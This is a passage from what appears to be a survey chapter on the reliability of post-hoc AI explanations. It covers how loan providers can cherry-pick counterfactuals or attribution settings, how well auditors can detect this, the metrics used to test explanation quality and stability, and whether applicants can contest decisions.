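In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has had her loan application rejected. The table ranks five candidate explanations by the number of features they change, then by Euclidean distance. The distance calculation rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the six rows of data, and counts a change of gender or job type as 1.

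| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| $e_2$ | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| $e_3$ | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| $e_4$ | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
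| $e_5$ | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the bank's rule is to change as few features as possible, it must send $e_1$, which reveals that gender affects the decision. Sending $e_3$ would be cherry-picking. But if the bank says its rule is to pick the smallest distance, $e_3$ ranks first and the bank can send a letter that doesn't mention gender. Both rules are common. Hinns and colleagues use "omittance" for hiding the real rule, or other parts of the specification, in this way.

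The distances of $e_1$ and $e_3$ differ by only 2 per cent, so smaller choices can also decide which comes first. If the bank adds up the absolute changes instead of using Euclidean distance, the two candidates tie at 1.3. If it keeps Euclidean distance but rescales by the ranges among all its customers, say €200,000 for income and 60 years for age, $e_1$ comes first again. An auditor who knows only that the bank "returns the nearest counterfactual" therefore can't determine which letter it should have sent.

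### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues used the Adult census data to test whether such selection can be detected when a provider secretly avoids counterfactuals that change sex, relationship or marital status. They considered three levels of access.

An auditor with full access has the code, the model, the seeds and the stated rule. Running DiCE with ten seeds on a random forest gave ten candidates per person. When the provider claimed to choose the candidate with the smallest distance, the auditor could rerun everything for ten people and find better candidates than the ones reported. When the provider claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no better candidates for the same ten people, because many candidates change equally few features and the provider could pick a harmless one among them. When the auditor checked 100 people, 8 had a better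 candidate.

At a rate of 8 per cent, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43 per cent chance of finding nothing, and would need to check about 36 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The audit therefore failed largely because it was small, and a larger one is feasible if the auditor can rerun the code. However many cases the auditor checks, though, the audit would not catch a provider who looked at the results first and then stated a rule that fits all of them.

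With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this information, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues made 200 runs on the same 500 people. They varied the model's seed 50 times and the counterfactual search's seed 50 times, each time with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of the resulting 100 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so by that measure the manipulated explanations looked better than the honest ones.

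This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and a ban can steer it away from changes that achieve nothing. Measures of the counterfactuals' distance and realism also varied a great deal between seeds, and even more between versions of DiCE. A provider could therefore blame an odd result on an ordinary choice of software.

The paper slightly overstates its result for the number of changed features when it calls cherry-picked explanations statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. If the ban made no difference, the restricted run should have had the lower number in about half of the pairs, but it did in only a quarter. The number therefore gives some evidence of cherry-picking, but too little to accuse a provider from one reported run, especially since a real auditor wouldn't have the matching honest run to compare it with. The experiment also covers only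 one dataset and one type of model.

An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the provider may have used any model, method and rule, every counterfactual is a possible candidate, and the auditor can't establish that a given one ranks first. At every level of access, an auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better candidate, but can rule it out only by checking all of them. For these reasons, they trust rules fixed in advance more than detection afterwards.

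They identify one exception. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model without interactions between features. One rejected applicant is told that she would have got the loan with an income above €50,000, and another is told that he would have got it with an income of €50,000 or less. In a linear model, more income either always helps or always hurts, so at least one of the two explanations can't have come from the model the bank described. Neither applicant could discover this without comparing explanations with the other.

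## Choosing settings by measured quality and stability

If a score could identify the right settings, a bank would be less able to choose the explanation it prefers. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a complicated model, so researchers score explanations indirectly. Quality scores measure whether the features an explanation ranks highest affect the model's output. Stability scores measure how much the explanation changes when the input or the settings change slightly.

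### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test, which Bansal and colleagues applied to their heatmaps, replaces features with a filler such as black pixels, starting with the highest-scoring features, and reruns the model after each step until only filler is left. The score is the sum of the model's outputs, and a lower score is better. The insertion test starts with only filler and restores the features in the same order until the input is complete, so a higher score is better.

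Suppose a model computes $4x_1 + x_2$ for an image of two pixels, the first mid-grey (0.5) and the second white (1). Integrated Gradients gives the pixels scores of 2 and 1 with a black baseline, but 0 and 0.5 with a mid-grey one, so the top-ranked pixel depends on the baseline. The table shows the model's outputs as a deletion test replaces one pixel at a time.

| Filler | First pixel replaced first | Second pixel replaced first |
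|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, then 0 (total 1) | 2, then 0 (total 2) |
| Mid-grey | 3, then 2.5 (total 5.5) | 2.5, then 2.5 (total 5) |

Of the black and grey baselines, the one that matches the filler scores better in the deletion test. The same happens with any linear model, because replacing feature $i$ with a filler value $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is exactly the score that Integrated Gradients gives with $b_i$ as the baseline. Deleting features in order of that score puts the largest drops first, which minimizes the total output over the deletion steps. A deletion test therefore can't give an analyst an independent reason to prefer black or grey, since the result depends on which one they chose as the filler.

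Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, also start from linear models. They prove that with a black filler, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method that averages the model's output over many random masks, all give the best possible order. They also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The proof of this second claim has a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so it raises the output most where the gradient is largest, and reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest total. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when the test adds noise, and on the weights times the input when it uses a black filler.

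They then scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50 with 11 fillers, including black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the filler. The ranking by insertion score was much steadier, but insertion starts from an image of pure filler, and on average about 80 per cent of the score came from images far from the training data. Insertion therefore probably rewards explanations that quickly give the network images like its training data, whatever the filler. The insertion ranking was less steady for a second network, a vision transformer. Subtracting one score from the other, much as Pihlgren and Främling did in their heatmap study, didn't remove the dependence on the filler.

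A good filler for the deleted part of an image would remove information and still leave an image that resembles the training data. Among the existing fillers, the ones that removed more information also pushed the images further from the data. Generating a realistic replacement doesn't solve this, because the replacement can restore the deleted information. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow, and the network's husky score won't fall.

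Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate filler image for each network, one that brings the values in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise between the two aims. But because each network has its own filler, scores are hard to compare between networks, and a filler that is neutral for the network may not be the comparison that a doctor or a loan applicant cares about.

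### Steering the test with ordinary settings

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far someone could manipulate the results of a deletion test using only settings that are common in the literature. They tested 18 combinations of settings, varying the number of pixels replaced per step, the filler (two kinds of noise, or blur) and whether the attributions were rescaled first. They compared the gradient, Kernel SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

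For handwritten digits, changing the filler from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. Its score fell from 25.19 to 19.31 (lower is better), while the gradient's rose from 20.23 to 22.96.

The researchers then searched for combinations that favoured each method. The table gives the results for a dataset of small chest X-rays.

| Settings chosen to favour | Gradient | Kernel SHAP | LRP |
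|---|---|---|---|
| No method (the usual settings) | 23.28 | 22.06 | 21.31 |
| Gradient | 19.61 | 19.99 | 25.86 |
| Kernel SHAP | 19.95 | 19.55 | 26.42 |
| LRP | 47.42 | 45.30 | 43.53 |

Any of the methods could rank first. Scores should mainly be compared within a row, because replacing fewer pixels at a time takes more steps, which appears to raise every score.

The X-ray results are the most extreme of the four datasets. Across all four, the researchers tried eight times to move a method into first place when it didn't rank first under the usual settings, and they succeeded three times. On ImageNet, the gradient ranked first in every reported result, but its average rank over all the combinations was the worst of the three methods. The search therefore probably missed some settings that would have put another method first.

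As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks:

$$\text{mean rank of } m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $A$ is the set of combinations, $M$ is the number of methods, and $R_m(a)$ runs from 0 for the best method to $M - 1$ for the worst. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The standard deviations were 0.14 to 0.31, so LRP's lead over Kernel SHAP means little. Averaging makes it harder to make a method look best by picking one favorable combination. But someone still has to choose what belongs in $A$, and a set with two kinds of noise and one kind of blur gives noise two thirds of the weight.

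### A test for every method

Deletion follows one path from the full input to pure filler. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a more general score. They subtract a random change $I$ from the input and compare the change in output that the attribution predicts with the one that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

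The user must choose the distribution of $I$, and that choice determines which method has the lowest infidelity. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, the best explanation is the gradient. If $I$ sets one feature to zero, the best is occlusion, once its scores are put on the same scale. Yeh and colleagues also give a distribution of random subsets under which the Shapley value is best, and confirm in an experiment that SHAP had the lowest infidelity there. Since each method is best under a different distribution, users can't choose between them by infidelity until they decide which changes to the input matter.

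Once that decision is made, the score can be very useful. In one experiment, each image had a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and another on the caption, and sixteen people tried to tell from an explanation which of the two a network used. They were right 88 per cent of the time with explanations built to predict the effect of removing either half. Their accuracy fell to between 47 and 53 per cent, about chance, with the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The gap is large, though each figure rests on only 32 answers.

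### Automatic tuning

Some software now chooses the settings automatically. In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that searches over 11 attribution methods and their settings, such as LIME's kernel width and number of samples. They tested it on a language model that matches social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined.

The tool maximises a weighted combination of two scores, faithfulness and plausibility. The faithfulness score comes from tests that remove the highest-scoring words or keep only those words. The plausibility score measures how well the explanation agrees with human annotators, who marked the words that justified the match in 512 pairs of posts and claims.

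Faithfulness varied little between methods, from 0.927 to 0.967, while plausibility ranged from 0.354 to 0.675, so plausibility largely determines the ranking when the two are weighted equally. Occlusion had the highest average, 0.819, and would stay first unless a user put more than 92 per cent of the weight on faithfulness. The similar faithfulness scores may mean that the methods are equally faithful, or that the test doesn't detect the differences between them.

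Plausibility is a reasonable target if the aim is an explanation people can follow, but it is poor evidence about the model. If the matching model relied on the name of the account that posted a message, the annotators would probably not have marked the name, and the tool would select settings that gave it a low score. In lending, annotators who expected a fair model would steer the tool away from explanations that mention race.

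The result also depends on how the search treats the two scores. An exhaustive search over 35 configurations selected the gradient when the tool combined the scores into one number, but occlusion when it treated them as separate goals. A faster search gave the same two answers with 14 trials, in about a third of the time.

### Measuring stability

Stability scores need no human annotations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, within a distance $\varepsilon$:

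$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert}$$

For categories, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare $x$ only with nearby examples in the real data. Yeh and colleagues drop the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert$$

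If both use the same distance $r$, max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz constant.

The rippled model $2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ shows the difference between max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant. Its gradient is 12 at $x = 0$ and falls as low as −8 within a distance of 0.01, so the gradient's max-sensitivity is 20. The Lipschitz constant is about 7,200 because the gradient changes by a large amount over a short distance. If the gradient jumps, as it can in a network with ReLU, the Lipschitz constant may be infinite while max-sensitivity stays finite.

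Random draws can distort both measures. If the explanations from two runs of LIME differ by 0.01 through chance alone, and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio of explanation change to input change is already 10. An analyst should fix the seed or subtract the noise floor before attributing a high ratio to the method.

Both formulas change the input and keep the settings fixed. To measure agreement across settings, an analyst can run $m$ settings on the same input and average the top-k overlap over all pairs:

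$$\text{agreement}_k(x) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of the $k$ most important features under setting $i$. When the loan applicant is explained against all past applicants and then against approved ones, the top-1 agreement is 0, because debt ranks first in one list and income in the other, but the top-2 agreement is 1. The result also depends on which settings the analyst tries, since explanations from ten nearly identical kernel widths will almost always agree.

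None of these measures has a natural threshold for an acceptable score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use their measure only to compare methods. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared three networks that classify chest X-rays, using 3,354 test images, and found that even their ranking by stability depended on the attribution method.

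A stable explanation may not be desirable when the model itself is erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model should see everything that influences its output, including noise, while someone trying to learn about the world needs only the influences that persist between similar inputs. An engineer debugging the rippled model therefore needs to see both the 12 and the −8.

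### Explanations that never change

A bank could tell every applicant that income was the main reason, without running the model. This explanation would have a max-sensitivity of 0 and perfect agreement across settings. Yeh and colleagues also point out that a constant explanation is the best one by max-sensitivity alone.

An explanation can be stable without being informative. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) computed gradient explanations at the last layer of a ResNet-18 and got almost the same grid pattern for every image. These explanations were among the most stable they tested. To check whether the explanations were informative, the researchers arranged photographs of four different objects in a square and measured how much of the heatmap fell on the correct one. The grid patterns did about as well as chance.

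The same patterns did well in a deletion test, where removing the pixels they highlighted made the network's confidence drop steeply, probably because a grid of missing pixels disrupts any photograph. The explanation therefore scored well on both stability and deletion, and only the third test showed that it was uninformative. SHAP had a milder version of this problem with K-Means reference data, which gave stable explanations that often differed from those based on the full data.

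Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* proposes a score for whether an explanation and the model's prediction are sensitive to the same parts of an image. The method hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how much the prediction and the explanation change. A constant explanation can't score well because it stays the same when the prediction changes.

This overcorrects. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input and exactly right, yet it would fail Tan's test. The measured change alone doesn't show whether an explanation should change, because that depends on the model and the question.

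### Reducing sampling error

Some remedies make an explanation more stable by estimating the same quantity more precisely. The simplest is to use more samples, though halving the error usually takes four times the computation.

Averaging several runs with different seeds is often equivalent to doing one larger run. For example, the average of ten SHAP runs with 100 random orderings each is as precise as one run with 1,000. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. In the earlier LIME example with a very narrow kernel, the ridge penalty shrank the slope from −0.99 to −0.38 with 5,000 points. Averaging ten such runs still gives about −0.38, while one run with 50,000 points gives about −0.86. When a method has a penalty like this, one larger run is therefore a safer use of the extra computation.

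An uncertainty interval shows the reader how much of the score could be due to chance, though it doesn't make the explanation more stable. Computing one requires several runs or a formula for the variance. If the intervals of the top two features overlap widely, the analyst shouldn't name just one of them as the main reason.

Intervals cover only sampling error. In the earlier LIME example with the cubic model, the wide fit has a slope of 2 and the narrow fit has a slope of −0.73, and both are correct for their own neighbourhoods. More samples would narrow the interval around 2 and make −0.73 look even less likely.

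### Averaging over the question

Averaging over settings can look like averaging over seeds, but it combines answers to different questions. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of fairness in explanations, uses such an average to reduce inconsistencies between methods like SHAP and LIME. It rescales each attribution so that the absolute scores sum to 1, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_e w_e\,\phi^{(e)}(x), \qquad w_e \ge 0, \quad \sum_e w_e = 1$$

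The user can set the weights or have software optimise them. For the loan applicant, equal weights on the two reference groups give income 43 per cent of the total and debt 38 per cent, so income is the main reason. If the group of all past applicants gets more than 58 per cent of the weight, debt becomes the main reason. The average is repeatable once the weights are fixed, but whoever sets them can still choose whether income or debt is the main reason.

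Without the rescaling, averaging over reference groups at least has a clear meaning. By Merrick and Taly's result, the average of the two SHAP explanations is the SHAP explanation for a mixed group, half drawn from all applicants and half from approved ones. An average of a gradient and a SHAP score has no such interpretation, because one is a slope and the other is a difference in output. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* objects to aggregation in general because it hides a disagreement that users should know about.

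Smoothing replaces the explanation at one input with an average over nearby inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad and of a version of LIME for continuous features. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by the noise level $\sigma$, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound.

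Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing can improve an explanation's infidelity as well as its max-sensitivity. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient cut its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, smoothing gradient times input reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left max-sensitivity at 1.15.

The infidelity test used large changes to the input, which a raw gradient isn't meant to describe. The table shows why this matters by comparing the predicted and actual changes in the rippled model's output as $x$ increases from 0.

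| Increase in $x$ | Gradient predicts | Smoothed gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.195 |

Smoothing improves the explanation for someone who cares about changes of 0.1 but makes it much worse for someone who cares about changes of 0.0001. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a conflict between fidelity to the model at the input and fidelity averaged over the input's neighbourhood.

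### Certified explanations

A low measured sensitivity only shows that the researcher's search found no nearby input with a very different explanation. A certificate is a proof that none exists within a given distance. Anani and colleagues produce one for each pixel of a heatmap:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and compute a heatmap.
2. Label the top $K$ per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
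3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies.
4. Keep a pixel's label if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of cases, after allowing for sampling error, and otherwise leave the pixel undecided.

The labels that remain can't change if someone alters the image by a total Euclidean distance of less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. Because the procedure relies on 100 samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

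That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold, either of which generally leaves more pixels undecided.

The researchers tested 12 methods on five networks with 100 ImageNet photographs. At the pixel level, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients received almost no certified labels. RISE and LRP received the most, and they also located objects well. The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original heatmap, and each image requires computing 100 explanations instead of one.

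Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify how stable a prediction is when hidden features are restored. They keep only the features an explanation ranks highest, hide the rest, then restore up to $r$ hidden features at random and measure how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, restoring three patches of a photograph changed the prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef", so the patches LIME had selected were not enough to settle the prediction.

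To estimate this rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random trials. For an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 738, however many features the input has. In their tests on image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based ones. For a language model, the methods were harder to tell apart.

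An older approach guarantees that adding up to a certain number of features cannot change the prediction, but only for a smoothed classifier, which averages its outputs over inputs with features dropped at random. If the classifier keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ additions. Covering even two additions requires dropping three quarters of the features, which makes the classifier noticeably less accurate. Jin and colleagues avoid this loss of accuracy by sampling from the original classifier, but their result applies to most additions instead of all of them.

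Neither kind of certificate helps with the choice of baseline. In the earlier two-pixel contrast example, switching Integrated Gradients from a black baseline to a white one moves all the credit to the other pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would almost never change which pixel ranks first in either explanation, so both would receive Anani and colleagues' certificate.

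## Whether a person can contest a decision with such an explanation

An explanation can pass every test of quality and stability and still give a rejected applicant no grounds for challenging the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that people should expect this whenever their interests conflict with those of whoever supplies the explanation. Applied to a bank and a loan applicant, the argument runs as follows:

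1. Legislators want people to receive explanations so that they can trust a system, challenge its decisions or do better next time. Only true explanations serve these purposes.
2. The bank supplies the explanation and doesn't want a challenge to succeed.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so there is no correct explanation to compare the bank's with.
4. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation.
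5. The bank can therefore pick a plausible explanation that suits it and that nobody can successfully dispute.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial contexts, post-hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful". Harm arises when people believe that a bank's decision had an objective justification, although the bank merely chose a convenient one. Bordt and colleagues don't object to explanations for debugging or scientific research. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to read directly, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial contexts.

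### Opposed interests and true explanations

A bank loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so the bank and the applicant both gain if someone finds a typing error in the applicant's income. Their interests conflict when an accurate explanation would expose something unlawful or embarrassing, such as a penalty for belonging to a certain group.

Bordt and colleagues also point out that people learn to trust a human expert over many exchanges, and that a wrong explanation would make them trust the expert less later. A rejected applicant usually gets one letter, so the bank has less reason to be accurate. The bank sends thousands of letters, and applicants who compared theirs might find contradictions, but the bank has an advantage partly because applicants rarely talk to each other.

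The third premise is correct within limits. An explanation can only include features in the data, so if a medical model has no record of whether a patient smokes, the explanation may attribute its prediction to the patient's age. Even with the same data, each method measures something different. Bordt and colleagues compare this to clustering, where people can group the same data in several ways, none more correct than the others. They accept that researchers can rule out methods that ignore the model altogether.

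However, a false explanation can be refuted even when more than one explanation is true. The loan applicant who was 20 points short would have got the loan with €10,000 more income or with about €6,700 less debt, so the bank could truthfully have given either explanation. If it had written that €5,000 more income would have been enough, anyone able to run the model could have shown that this was false, because €5,000 adds only 10 points.

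The bank's discretion comes mainly from choosing among true explanations, and it can choose the one that helps the applicant least. A rule requiring accurate explanations would not prevent this. The amount of choice depends on the data, as the repeated SHAP runs showed, and counterfactuals usually leave the bank more choice than attributions do.

### Claims that hold under every setting

If reasonable settings give different explanations, some statements may still be true of all of them. Let $S$ be a set of settings that both sides accept, and let $\phi^{(s)}$ be the attribution under setting $s$. A claim $C$ survives the choice of setting if

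$$C\bigl(\phi^{(s)}\bigr) \text{ is true for every } s \in S$$

For the claim that feature $i$ is among the $k$ most important, this means that its worst rank is still good enough:

$$\max_{s \in S}\, \text{rank}_i(s) \le k$$

Compared with all past applicants, the loan applicant's SHAP scores were −15 for debt, −8 for income and −5 for time in the job. Compared with approved applicants, they were −12, −30 and −10. The table shows whether four claims hold under each set of scores.

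| Claim | All applicants | Approved applicants | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt was the main reason | True | False | No |
| Income was the main reason | False | True | No |
| Debt lowered the score more than time in the job did | True | True | Yes |
| Debt lowered the score by at least 12 points | True | True | Yes |

The ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe affects some claims much more than others. The bank can't defend a letter that gives a single main reason, but it can't plausibly deny that debt counted against the applicant.

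Checking two settings can sometimes cover infinitely many. By Merrick and Taly's result, the SHAP scores for a mixture of the two reference groups are a weighted average of the scores for each. If all past applicants get a weight of $w$ and approved applicants get the rest, then

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = -(12 + 3w), \qquad \phi_{\text{job}} = -(10 - 5w)$$

Debt therefore lowers the score more than time in the job does for every $w$ between 0 and 1, and always by at least 12 points.

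A claim can hold under every setting and still be false if all the settings share a flaw. LIME and SHAP both query the model on unrealistic inputs, and the deceptive models described earlier rely on this. Trying more kernel widths or more reference groups might not reveal the deception.

The two sides also have to agree on $S$. Adding a setting can remove a claim from the list of survivors but can never add one. Suppose the bank insists on also comparing the applicant with people who owe €10,000 too, because it wants to know why this applicant scored lower than others with similar debts. Debt then gets a score of −3 × (10 − 10) = 0, so the claim about 12 points fails, and the two sides are now disputing who decides which settings are reasonable rather than which explanation is right.

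A large set $S$ of settings helps the bank if the applicant has to show under every setting that group membership lowered the score, but not if the bank has to show under every setting that it had no effect. In the earlier example of a bank that penalises members of group 0, group membership had a SHAP score of −1.0 with everyone as reference data and 0 with only group 0. If $S$ includes both settings, neither side can prove its claim.

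The test is then inconclusive, and the side with the burden of proof loses. A larger set makes it harder for that side to prove its claim, so a regulator who specifies the set also needs to specify which side bears the burden.

### An examiner who can run the model

Bordt and colleagues make a second argument, which doesn't depend on how ambiguous explanations are. An outside examiner checking the bank's explanations must at least find out whether they have anything to do with the model, which requires running the model on chosen inputs. An examiner who can do that can test the decisions directly and doesn't need the explanations.

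They consider two levels of access. With minimal access, the examiner can describe any hypothetical person to the bank and receive the decision and the explanation, without seeing how the bank computed either. This lets the examiner compare, for instance, how often the model approves members of different groups in a dataset the examiner chooses. With full access, the examiner also has the code and training data, and can retrain the model or generate other explanations. But even then, the examiner can't show that the bank chose the wrong explanation from several reasonable ones.

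The argument is convincing when an examiner wants to know whether a model directly uses a protected characteristic. In the group example, the model's output for the applicant was 0.9, and it rises to 2.9 if the examiner resubmits the same applicant as a member of group 1. The examiner can therefore find the two-point penalty with one extra query, whatever reference data the bank prefers.

Bordt and colleagues write that with query access "the explanations are useless", but this is less convincing as a general rule because an examiner can't test everything. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and an explanation can suggest where to look first. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and say the important thing is that the examiner designs them. On that view, the main problem is that the bank picks the settings,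 and an examiner could reasonably run SHAP with different ones.

If applicants have a legal right to a truthful explanation, the examiner also has to check whether the explanation they received matches the model. Testing only the decisions would not show whether the bank had respected that right.

Resubmitting an application with one feature changed also fails to detect a model that uses the applicant's district as a stand-in for ethnicity. Comparing approval rates between groups might raise this suspicion but wouldn't show whether the difference was justified. Bordt and colleagues leave open which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish by querying the model.

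Most applicants are in a much weaker position than the examiner, because they have only one decision and one letter and can't try other inputs. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between contesting a model's output, contesting how the model arrived at it and contesting the model as a whole in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. An applicant doesn't need an explanation to contest the output, since they can object to the refusal itself. For the other two, the explanation is the applicant's only information about the model.

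An attribution may not give a person enough information to contest a decision, even if nobody disputes the settings used to produce it. Leofante and colleagues describe a lender that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave would learn from an attribution only that the career break was the reason. Seeing the rule itself would give the applicant a much stronger basis for an objection, because it would show that the lender disregards why people take breaks. They also criticise most current methods for giving a single answer and allowing no follow-up questions.

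### Justification, recourse and contestation

An explanation can be useful for different purposes, and people sometimes don't say which one they mean. Huang and Grote (2026) separate three in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. The table applies them to the loan applicant.

| Purpose | Question | Information that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the bank use this model at all? | Tests of accuracy and fairness across all applicants |
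| Recourse | How can the applicant get a loan next time? | "You would have got the loan with €10,000 more income" |
| Contestation | Should the bank withdraw this refusal? | "You would have got the loan if you belonged to the other group" |

Justification is mostly a matter for experts, who judge the model by its record. Recourse assumes that the past decision was sound and concerns a future one, whereas a person who contests a decision suspects that something was wrong with it. The provider may then have a reason to hide the error, since it could lose trust or be held liable.

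Huang and Grote define contestability as having information a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require this evidence to be strong enough to start a review, but not necessarily strong enough to overturn the decision.

The lower standard makes ambiguity less of an obstacle. A reviewer could open a case if a worrying claim holds under at least one reasonable setting, and overturn the decision only if it holds under all of them. The group score of −1.0 would then be enough to start a review, even though it disappears with different reference data. Testing more settings would help the applicant get a review, since any one of them could reveal a reason for concern. But the applicant still has to learn about the unfavourable result, and the bank may have shown only the favourable one.

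Counterfactuals that help people get a better decision in future (recourse) seldom help them contest the one they received. Useful recourse advice focuses on things people can change, such as their debts, so it leaves out fixed traits such as race or age, which evidence of discrimination usually concerns. A bank can therefore follow the research literature's advice on recourse, send every applicant the most achievable change, and never reveal anything that would support a complaint, even if it doesn't intend to hide anything.

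Huang and Grote argue that people should be allowed to rely on any counterfactual that would have reversed the decision, not only the nearest one. In their example, Kenji would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. He should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year counts as the smaller change. This seems right, because the bank or employer chooses how to measure distance.

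### Three kinds of error

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals on three kinds of faulty decision, starting with discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and the employers' software used a personality test to screen candidates. The useful counterfactual is that a better test result would have got him an interview. But to contest the decision, he would also have to show that his illness caused the low result and didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Someone else given the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

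Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. Suppose that being a woman and belonging to a minority each cost an applicant 12 points, and that she has a score of 40 where 60 is required. Changing either characteristic alone gives 52, so the refusal stands. Changing both gives 64, and she gets the loan. With $m$ characteristics that each have two values, the number of combinations to try is

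$$2^m - 1$$

which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five. Huang and Grote conclude that the cost of ruling out discrimination with counterfactuals grows exponentially.

The problem is smaller if the applicant can see scores. In this example, changing one characteristic would raise the score from 40 to 52 and immediately reveal the penalty. If the model adds up the effects of the characteristics, five such queries would be enough, instead of 31. All 31 may still be necessary when the characteristics matter only in combination.

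Some models are accurate in general but wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right for 95 per cent of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5 per cent.

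An examiner who tested the model for bias would probably not discover this error, because neither the model nor the examiner has information about Yaojun's condition. Errors like this are a better reason to give individual explanations than discrimination is. However, to contest the decision using the explanation, Yaojun would need to know a good deal about iron, anaemia and his own illness.

The third kind of error is in the data. A bank denies Aisha, another invented applicant, a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to include that ratio, with a target value she had already reached. It would be much easier for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

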